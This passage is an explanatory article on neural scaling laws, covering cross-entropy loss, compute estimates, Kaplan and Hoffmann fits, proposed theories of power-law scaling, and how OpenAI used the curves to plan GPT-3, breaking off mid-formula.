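# Scaling-law curves as a justification for large AI training investments

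## What a scaling curve is and what decision it informs

A scaling curve is a line on a graph showing how a language model's prediction errors change with the amount of computation used to train it. When researchers train a series of models, each larger than the last, the errors usually shrink along a smooth path. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported such curves, measured at OpenAI. AI laboratories have since extended the curves to predict the errors of models not yet built, and have used these predictions to argue that a larger, more expensive training run would pay off. The curve predicts only the errors, so deciding whether the improvement is worth the money also takes a business judgement.

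### Training and loss

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are the words and word pieces into which software splits text before processing it. Common words are usually one token, and rare words are usually several. OpenAI's 2020 models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input text into probabilities for the next token. They start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Training runs real text through the model, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Two numbers describe the scale of a run: N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. Hoffmann,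 Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built a model called Chinchilla to test their own scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with an N of 70 billion and a D of 1.4 trillion.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For a single prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the" and the next token is "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. The loss would be about 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, on every prediction.

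A model's loss is the average of this quantity over a large body of text kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose. Even a small fall in loss, from 3.0 to 2.9 nats, means the probability on the correct token has risen by about a tenth, in the geometric mean across the test text. Losses are comparable only between models that use the same vocabulary and test text, because splitting the text differently changes what one token contains.

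### Compute

Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. A rule of thumb links it to the two numbers above:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues get the factor of 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each of its N parameters in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. A second pass, backwards through the model, works out how to adjust the parameters and takes roughly twice as many operations. Together the passes take about 6N operations per token, so a run that processes D tokens takes about 6ND. The count leaves out some work that depends on how much preceding text the model takes in, which was a small share of the total for most of the models in their study.

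For Chinchilla, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Hoffmann and colleagues state the budget as 5.76 × 10^23, so the approximation is accurate to within a few percent. Because numbers this large are awkward, researchers often use the petaflop-day (PF-day), which is the work a machine does in a full day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Chinchilla took roughly 6,800 PF-days. A single machine of that speed would have needed more than 18 years, so laboratories spread a run over thousands of chips.

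If hardware and prices are held fixed, the horizontal axis of a scaling curve, which shows compute, also shows cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, gives one version of the conversion in its 2026 analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. It divides the number of operations in a run by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI puts the chip's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chip sustains 40 percent of that peak and rents for $2 an hour, both figures assumed here only for illustration, a run of Chinchilla's size would take about 413,000 chip-hours and cost about $830,000. A run with 100 times the compute would cost about $83 million.

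### The shape of the curve

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss and compute, it has the form L(C) = aC^(−b), where a and b are positive constants. Multiplying compute by ten therefore multiplies loss by 10^(−b) at any starting level of compute.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C, a straight line with slope −b. A power law is therefore straight on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, and anyone can extend it with a ruler. Most researchers who study these trends use a power law. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) covers more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which do so.

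A straight line on such a graph can hide how slowly the loss falls. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the exponent b is small in many language-model experiments, so even a large increase in compute may reduce the loss only modestly. With b = 0.05, about the figure in the 2020 study, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

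Nor can the loss fall for ever. After the words "She was born in", a great many tokens could reasonably follow, and no model could know which one a particular writer chose. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the part of the loss that no model could remove the irreducible loss, and the rest the reducible loss. Adding the floor to the power law gives

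L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where c is the irreducible loss. In their interpretation, c estimates the entropy of the data, meaning its built-in unpredictability, and the term aC^(−b) estimates how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a formula of this kind for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. On logarithmic axes the total loss now bends as it nears the floor, and only the reducible loss follows a straight line.

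Nobody can observe c directly. Researchers estimate it along with a and b by fitting the curve, and it is hard to determine precisely while the measured losses are still far above it. Henighan and colleagues estimated c for images and video, but wrote that even the largest language models of 2020 did not yet allow a meaningful estimate for natural language.

### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory has trained three small models, using 1, 10 and 100 PF-days of compute. It wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 100 times as much compute as the largest of these.

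| Run | Compute (PF-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| Trained | 10 | 3.30 | 1.60 |
| Trained | 100 | 2.98 | 1.28 |
| Forecast | 10,000 | 2.52 | 0.82 |

Three losses are just enough to solve for the three unknowns, which gives a floor c of 1.70 nats. Subtracting c from each loss gives the reducible losses in the last column, which fall by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. They lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, with b equal to about 0.097. The target is two more tenfold increases away, so its reducible loss should be 1.28 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.82. Adding the floor gives a forecast loss of 2.52 nats.

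The choice of formula affects the predicted loss. Without a floor, the laboratory would fit a straight line to the logarithms of the raw losses. This line passes within 0.015 nats of all three points, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimate between runs that differ only in their random seed. Yet at 10,000 PF-days the line gives a loss of 2.40 instead of 2.52. Partly for this reason, real fits use many more than three runs.

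The example also assumes that each run used its compute well. The rule C ≈ 6ND fixes only the product of N and D. A budget of 10,000 PF-days could train a model with 72 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or one with 720 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the two models would probably reach different losses. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with too few parameters cannot represent all the patterns in language, and that even a very large model does poorly if trained on too little text. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given budget is called compute-optimal. A scaling curve that plots loss against compute alone normally assumes a split close to this one.

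### The decision

The forecast matters because a frontier run, meant to produce one of the most capable models of its time, occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual cost of training a large model in the tens of millions of dollars, but the most expensive runs cost far more. Dror Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows the record training cost rising from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Runs have also grown longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and expects frontier systems to reach that limit around 2027.

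A researcher who picks a bad setting for a small model can start again the next day, but a laboratory can hardly test a run like this at full size first, because the test would cost as much as the run itself. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it is "typically only feasible to train these large models once". OpenAI gives a similar reason for its forecasting work on GPT-4, saying that extensive tuning of the particular model was not feasible at that scale.

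Developers also have to commit the money before they know the result. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the training budget is often set in advance, as a number of chips and a length of time to use them. The laboratory or its suppliers sign the data-centre contracts behind this budget even earlier. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing, according to its prospectus. With chip leases, the total was as much as $750 billion. Anthropic must pay much of the cloud bill even if customers make little use of its models. These sums cover running models for customers as well as training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development of future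 models alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investments across the industry and presents them as a sustained commitment to scaling up compute.

Small runs use far less compute than the large run they are used to forecast. The three in the invented example used 111 PF-days in total, about 1 percent of the large run's compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the attraction of scaling laws as the ability to study a model at small scale, with little compute, and then extrapolate to large scale. But a laboratory runs a great many of these experiments. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute.

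A laboratory with a scaling curve can thus put a number on the model before paying for it, and can compare the proposed run with a smaller one, or with spending the money on something else. But the number is in nats. In the invented example the loss falls from 2.98 to 2.52, which means that the probability on the correct token, in the geometric mean, rises from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Nothing on the graph indicates whether this is worth 10,000 PF-days. To get from the curve to a reason for spending, the laboratory needs a longer argument:

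1. The losses of small runs lie on a curve.
2. The curve continues to the size of the planned run.
3. The laboratory divides the budget well between parameters and training tokens, so that the planned run can reach the loss on the curve.
4. The lower loss brings useful abilities, such as answering questions correctly or writing working code.
5. Those abilities are worth more than the run costs.

The first three steps concern loss, the fourth moves from loss to what people can do with the model, and the fifth concerns money. The curve justifies the investment only if all five steps hold. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each step, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59 percent sure that all five hold. If a step fails, the model may still earn back its cost for reasons unrelated to the forecast, but the laboratory would need some justification other than the curve.

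## How OpenAI's 2020 study measured the curve

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, found before OpenAI did that the errors of small runs lie on a curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model on each portion. Then they plotted that model's error against the amount of data. The experiments took about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips.

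On every task, the error fell as a power law once the model had enough data to do better than guessing. The exponents were about 0.07 for models that predict words, 0.09 for models that predict characters, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for speech and images. Older theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes four times the data at an exponent of 0.5 and about 20,000 times the data at 0.07.

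A better model design lowered the whole curve but left its slope nearly unchanged. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs with less computation by using small datasets, and that developers could use the curves to project how much computation a given accuracy would require. They expected each curve to flatten eventually at an error no model could remove, but none of their real tasks had reached that point. The straightness of their lines calls for some caution, because the researchers partly used the line as a standard that the runs had to meet. When the word models drifted above it on the larger portions of the data, the researchers took this as a sign of poor training settings. Adjusting the settings was sensible engineering, and it usually closed much of the gap.

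The Baidu curves had one variable, the amount of data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into a single formula. Leaving out an adjustment for models so small that they only guess, it is

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the number of training examples (words, for language), m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. They tested it by extrapolation. They fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and predicted the errors of the larger runs. On a collection of Wikipedia text, the predictions were off by 0.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percent. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the average was 4.5 percent.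 The largest language model in these tests had 41 million parameters.

### OpenAI's experiments

Kaplan and colleagues published their study on 23 January 2020. They extended the measurements to much larger models and added compute as a third variable. Nearly all their models were Transformers, the neural-network design behind the GPT series. A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. In the standard design, the parameter count is about 12 × depth × width².

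The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts that earned at least three points from other users. The researchers varied the amount of text from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. A typical run updated the parameters 250,000 times and processed about 524,000 tokens per update. The total was about 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full collection.

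These parameter counts leave out the embeddings, a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The table accounts for most of the parameters in a small model but only a small share in a large one. A model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embeddings, models of different depths appeared to follow different trends. When they left them out, the points fell onto a single line, except for models with only one layer or with extreme proportions.

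The proportions otherwise made little difference. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, although its ratio of width to depth was more than 20 times as large. One possible reason, which the study cites, is that a deep network behaves like many shallower networks whose outputs are averaged. Liu's later *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* proposes instead that width and depth each reduce a separate part of the loss, and that near the best ratio, a change in shape raises one part by roughly as much as it lowers the other. Liu estimates that the best ratio is about 70 and that any ratio from 30 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss. The parameter count alone therefore describes a model well enough for a laboratory to plan a large run without searching for the right shape at full size.

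The researchers also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages. The loss on each fell with the loss on WebText2, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant. So the trend also held for text outside WebText2, which was made up of pages that Reddit users liked.

### The three laws

The study gives one law for each factor that can hold a model back, assuming that the other two do not:

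| Limiting factor | Fitted law | Effect of doubling the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5 percent lower loss |
| Training tokens | L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6 percent lower loss |
| Compute, in PF-days | L(Cmin) = (3.1 × 10^8 / Cmin)^0.050 | 3 percent lower loss |

The large constants have no deeper meaning, since they depend on the vocabulary.

The researchers measured the three laws under different conditions. For the parameter law, they trained models of many sizes on the whole text collection until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For the data law, they trained a single model design with about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. They reported that the parameter law holds over six orders of magnitude, the compute law over eight, and the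 data law over little more than two, so the study provided the least evidence about how much text a large model needs.

The parameter and data laws also interact. If a laboratory enlarges the model but not the training text, the model eventually starts to memorise that text, and its loss on new text stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula to runs that varied both model size and the amount of data, and concluded that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid this problem.

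### Correcting compute for batch size

The compute in the third law, Cmin, is an adjusted figure. Training updates the parameters after each batch, a group of tokens that the chips process at the same time. Each token would change the parameters slightly differently, and the update averages those changes. With a small batch the average is noisy, so adding tokens improves each update and the run needs fewer updates. Past a certain size, the average is already accurate, and further tokens mostly waste compute.

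The researchers described the trade-off with a formula from earlier work at OpenAI. If S is the number of updates and E the number of tokens processed on the way to a given loss, then

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

where Smin and Emin are the smallest possible values of each. No run can reach both minimums together. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. At this size a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens, which is a reasonable compromise between time and compute.

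In the measurements, the critical batch size depended on the loss and hardly at all on the size of the model. It doubled with every 13 percent fall in loss. From the fitted formula, it is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. The standard batch of 524,000 tokens was therefore too large for the weakest models. Cmin is an estimate of the compute a run would have used with a very small batch, and the formula is

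Cmin = C / (1 + B/Bcrit)

where B is the actual batch size and Bcrit the critical one. At a loss of 4 nats, only about a third of the compute was strictly necessary, compared with two thirds at a loss of 3.

The small runs wasted the most compute, which made the raw curve too steep. Correcting for this lowered the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. The difference matters in a forecast. Extended to 10,000 PF-days, the raw law gives a loss of 1.52 nats and the corrected law gives 1.68. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the corrected law for predictions.

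### Large models, stopped early

The study also gave advice on how to divide a fixed amount of compute, which it derived from the way loss falls during a run. For a model with N parameters after S updates, again adjusted for batch size, the fitted formula was

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats. The second is 0.31 after 10,000 updates and 0.05 after 100,000, so training ten times as long lowers the loss by only about 0.25 nats.

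On a fixed budget, a larger model must make fewer updates. Making the model 1 percent larger lowers the first term, the loss it would eventually reach, by about 0.077 percent. It also means 1 percent fewer updates, which raises the second term, the extra loss from stopping early, by about 0.76 percent. The two changes cancel when the second term is a tenth of the first, so the best plan is to stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above its eventual level. For the billion-parameter model, that is after about 14,000 updates.

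Most researchers at the time trained for much longer than the study recommended. The study compared its recommendation with what it took as typical practice, stopping when the loss was 2 percent above its final value. To reach the same loss, the recommended run used a model 2.7 times as large, made 7.7 times fewer updates and needed 65 percent less compute. Model size could also vary fairly widely, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20 percent more compute. A developer who expected heavy use might train a smaller model despite the extra compute, because it would be cheaper to run afterwards.

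In these fits, the best model size grows with the compute budget C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens grows as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory should train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Nearly all the extra text goes into larger batches, which more chips can process side by side, so the number of updates barely rises. In principle, a laboratory could therefore carry out a much larger run by buying more chips, without waiting much longer for the result.

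The derivation also predicts an exponent of 0.054 for the compute law, close to the measured 0.050. But both numbers come from largely the same runs, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in how the researchers had trained the models. Hoffmann and colleagues found such a fault in 2022. After they corrected it, the best plan used smaller models and far more text.

### Power law or logarithm?

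Kaplan and colleagues also tried formulas other than a power law, including a logarithm, in which each doubling of the model subtracts the same number of nats instead of the same percentage. For model size, their two fits were

L = (N / 8.8 × 10^13)^(−0.076)

L = −0.25 ln(N / 7.1 × 10^12)

The first is the law for parameters written another way. Here are the losses from each formula, in nats:

| Parameters | Power law | Logarithm |
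|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.79 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 0.93 |

Between 3 million and 30 million parameters, the power-law and logarithmic curves are never more than 0.03 nats apart. That is little more than the random variation between runs, so a researcher with only those models could hardly have told which formula was right. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap is nearly 0.2 nats, which is large enough to tell them apart. The measured losses followed the power law, which the researchers found much more accurate than the logarithm. They judged the fits by eye and reported no statistical test.

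At 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the study, the power law predicts a loss of 1.60 nats and the logarithm predicts 0.93. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 20 percent and 39 percent on the correct token. A laboratory that relied on the logarithm would therefore have expected far more from its money. The logarithm can also be rejected without any data, because it predicts a loss of zero at 7.1 trillion parameters and a negative loss beyond that, and cross-entropy loss cannot be negative.

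The power law has a similar fault much further out, because its predicted loss approaches zero even though text is never fully predictable. The comparison therefore supports the power law over the logarithm within and somewhat beyond the measured range, but cannot show that the power law is the right formula. Another candidate is a power law with a floor, such as the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares that formula with OpenAI's and points out that the two behave similarly over a certain range of compute but very differently far beyond it.

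The floor also changes the exponents, so an exponent is hard to interpret without the formula it came from. In the 2022 fit, the exponent for parameters is about 0.34, more than four times OpenAI's 0.076. Both can describe much the same losses, because 0.34 describes how fast only the reducible part of the loss falls. Liu regards the early exponents as biased because the fits assumed a floor of zero.

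### The limits the study stated

Kaplan and colleagues listed many weaknesses in their own study. They had no theory to explain the laws, and without one, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". The fits were poor for the smallest amounts of data. The researchers left one-layer models out of the compute and parameter fits, and also left the largest models out of the parameter fit because those had not finished training. They reported that including the excluded models changed little. They had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each update) for runs that stopped early, the kind they recommended. Power laws also mean diminishing returns, and the researchers left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks.

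The study's scaling laws contradict each other at large enough amounts of compute. If a laboratory divides its compute (C) as the study recommends, the amount of training text (D) grows slowly, as C^0.27. Under the law for data, the loss on a limited amount of text falls as D^(−0.095), so the lowest loss possible with that text should fall roughly as C^(−0.03). The law for compute has the loss falling faster, as C^(−0.05), so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows.

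Under the study's fitted constants, the laws for compute and data cross at about 10,000 PF-days, with a model of about a trillion parameters and a loss of about 1.7 nats. With ten times that compute, following the study's advice would mean training on about 450 billion tokens. The compute law then gives a loss of 1.49 nats, but the data law allows nothing below 1.58, so at least one of the laws must fail by that point.

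The position of the crossing is very uncertain, because small changes in the exponents move it a long way. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it could be ten times lower or higher. They also conjectured that a Transformer at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the irreducible loss of language. The conjecture depended on their rule for dividing compute, which turned out to be wrong.

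A trillion parameters was almost 700 times the size of the largest model in the study, so the contradiction did not affect any training run foreseeable in 2020. But compute budgets approached the crossing quickly, and two years later Chinchilla took about 6,800 PF-days. Anyone using the curve to justify a run of that size was relying on it close to the point where, according to the study, the laws should break down.

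### Images, video and mathematics

One way to find out whether the curve was special to language was to try other kinds of data. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included Kaplan, McCandlish and several other authors of the first study, trained Transformers on images, videos, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. An image became a sequence of colour values, which the model predicted one at a time, just as it would predict words. This time the researchers fitted a power law with a constant added, and the reducible loss followed it closely in each case:

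| Data | Exponent for compute | Fall in reducible loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35 percent |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 31 percent |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21 percent |
| Video | 0.14 | 28 percent |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32 percent |

Models trained on the smallest images came close to the irreducible loss, which allowed a test that language did not. The fit puts this loss at 602 nats for an 8 × 8 image, and by the fitted law, a run of just 1 PF-day comes within about 4 nats of it. The power law still held that close to the irreducible loss, which is good evidence for the formula with a constant. The researchers also estimated the constant from runs that varied the amount of data, and got 599 nats.

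For larger images of 32 × 32 pixels, the curve continues smoothly downward, but the same kind of fit implies that getting within 1 nat of the floor would take about 10^26 PF-days, far more compute than any conceivable budget could buy.

As image models grew, their loss sometimes flattened while their usefulness kept improving. The researchers took the models trained on 32 × 32 images and trained them further to name the objects in photographs. Larger models made steadily fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling. In mathematics, the researchers tested models on problems harder than any in training. Larger models did better only to the extent that they had a lower loss on the training problems, so models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well.

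Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute roughly as C^0.7 for every kind of data, and read this as support for the advice to put most new compute into larger models. Because they used much the same approach as the first study, their result was a weaker check on that advice than the number of datasets might suggest. They also found the contradiction between compute and data again, this time with images. To resolve it, they proposed that small models learn inefficiently from a single pass through the text or images, and that part of the gain from size comes from reducing this inefficiency. Once it is gone, the curve for compute would bend and follow the slower curve for data, and the best balance between model size and data might change.

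### Why loss might follow a power law

A good theory would help with the second step of the investment argument, because it could predict how far the curve continues and what might bend it. Researchers have proposed several theories but disagree about whether the power law comes from the data or from the model.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which Kaplan co-wrote, explains the curve geometrically. Real data may have thousands of measurements per example but vary in far fewer independent ways, so the examples lie near a surface with only d dimensions. A model learns the surface by filling the gaps between the examples it has seen. With D examples, the distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), which is a power law, and on a smooth surface the error shrinks with the distance. More dimensions mean a smaller exponent, which would explain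 why models improve so slowly on complicated data such as language. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small datasets and found that the estimated dimension predicted the exponent for model size.

A more popular explanation is that the data itself contains power laws. Word frequencies, for example, follow Zipf's law, a power law in which a few words are very common and a great many are rare. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes how such a pattern can carry over to the loss. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, that the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k², and that a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining shares add up to an amount roughly proportional to 1/n.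 If n grows in proportion to the model's size, the loss is a power law in size. According to the paper, many of the worked-out theories use linear models with a different measure of error, which are very different from real language models.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from statistical properties of language. It moves from Zipf's law to Heaps' law, by which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. It then moves to Hilberg's hypothesis, that the total unpredictability of a passage also includes a term that grows as a power of its length. Given these, limits on data, parameters and compute produce the scaling law. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the paper does not explain why language should satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis.

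The most concrete success of the data-based view is a numerical prediction. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens in a text weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer. From these two measurements alone, without fitting any parameters, they calculated the exponent for the amount of data. It closely matched the curves of models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and on text from Wikipedia. This is strong evidence, because a formula with no adjustable parameters could easily have been wrong. The result covers only the case where data is the limit, and they tested it on datasets much smaller than those of a frontier run.

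Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, instead look for the cause in the design of the model. A model that has to represent more features of language than it has dimensions can store them all by letting their representations overlap, which causes some interference. When a great many directions share a space with m dimensions, their average squared overlap is proportional to 1/m, so this part of the loss also falls in proportion to 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is. Four families of openly available language models matched the prediction.

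A second mechanism concerns training time. A language model ends with a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The next token in text is often nearly certain, and a softmax needs ever larger scores to approach certainty, so progress slows. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports toy-model experiments in which the loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 as long as a single softmax layer had to produce such sharply peaked probabilities, even if that layer was in the middle of the network.

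Liu, first author of the superposition paper, combined these ideas in one formula. The loss is a floor plus three terms, which shrink as 1/width, 1/depth and 1/time^(1/3). In a well-proportioned model, width and depth both grow as the cube root of the parameter count, so the exponents for parameters and data should both be 1/3. If compute, C, is divided well between the two, the reducible loss should fall as C^(−1/6). Fitting the formula to about 200 of the runs behind the Chinchilla study gave exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. The first two agree with the theory within their margins of error. The third is more than three margins of error below 1/3, which Liu attributes to using the amount of data as a stand-in for training time.

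*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes this, hypothesizing that changes to the data or to details of the architecture alter the coefficients of the power laws but not their exponents. The Baidu result fits this well, since better designs lowered the curve without changing its slope. The image results fit less well, because the compute exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.10 as the pictures became sharper. However, the softmax argument requires sharply peaked probabilities, so it may not apply to pixels.

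The disagreement affects whether a laboratory can change its training text and still trust the slope it measured on small runs. It can if the exponents come from the architecture. But if they come from the statistics of the text, a new mixture of data could change the slope, and the laboratory would have to measure it again. Neither view predicts where the floor will be. In September 2026, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* still described the origins of the power laws as a matter of debate.

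## How the curve was used to plan GPT-3

GPT-3 was OpenAI's first chance to use the scaling laws on a very large training run. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest in the scaling study. Brown and colleagues announced the model on 28 May 2020, four months after that study appeared, and several people worked on both. The scaling laws clearly influenced how OpenAI used its compute. It is much less clear that anyone paid for the compute because of them, since Microsoft, which supplied the computers, had approved its investment in OpenAI the summer before.

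### Eight models and one amount of text

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, each on 300 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Batch size (tokens) | Compute (PF-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 2.6 |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 7.4 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 15.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 27.5 |
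| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 55.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 139 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 268 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 3,640 |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calculates training compute with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest of the eight training runs took about 14 times as much compute as the next largest, and seven times as much as the other seven combined.

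OpenAI trained the series partly as an experiment. Brown and colleagues wrote that training models of many sizes would let them test whether the loss kept falling smoothly, as the scaling study suggested, and whether results on practical language tasks improved in the same way. OpenAI therefore planned GPT-3 using a curve that it had not yet confirmed at that scale.

The training text came from a collection of about 500 billion tokens. Most of it was a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from WebText2, two sets of books and Wikipedia. The researchers drew more often on the sources they considered better, so the largest model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI had enough text to train on more than 300 billion tokens, so a shortage of text does not explain why it chose that number.

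### What the scaling laws decided

The clearest influence was on the split between parameters and tokens. Citing the scaling study, Brown and colleagues say that they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their own compute estimates for earlier models show how large the change was. RoBERTa-Large came from Facebook and T5-11B from Google:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (PF-days) | Tokens per parameter |
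|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 49 | 5,600 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 55 | 110 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 382 | 91 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 | 1.7 |

OpenAI trained the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large took, but on about a seventh of the text and with more than seven times as many parameters.

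The scaling work also let Brown and colleagues make two engineering choices without a search at full scale. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's proportions hardly affect its loss, so Brown and colleagues could choose the depth and width that were easiest to divide among their chips. They chose batch sizes by measuring the noise in training updates, which determines the critical batch size.

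The list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the scaling study, with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using scaling laws to help guide decisions about model size and data. This is the best direct evidence that the curves affected the plan. It dates from May 2020, before GPT-3 had become a commercial success, although Kaplan and McCandlish were among the paper's authors.

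The scaling laws could not have set GPT-3's total compute budget, however, because a power law has no point at which a developer should stop. The total of 3,640 PF-days presumably depended on how many chips OpenAI had and how long it could use them.

### A smaller model than the recipe advised

OpenAI did not follow its own recipe exactly. For a run that uses its compute as well as possible, Kaplan and colleagues give the best number of parameters as

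N = 1.3 × 10^9 × Cmin^0.73

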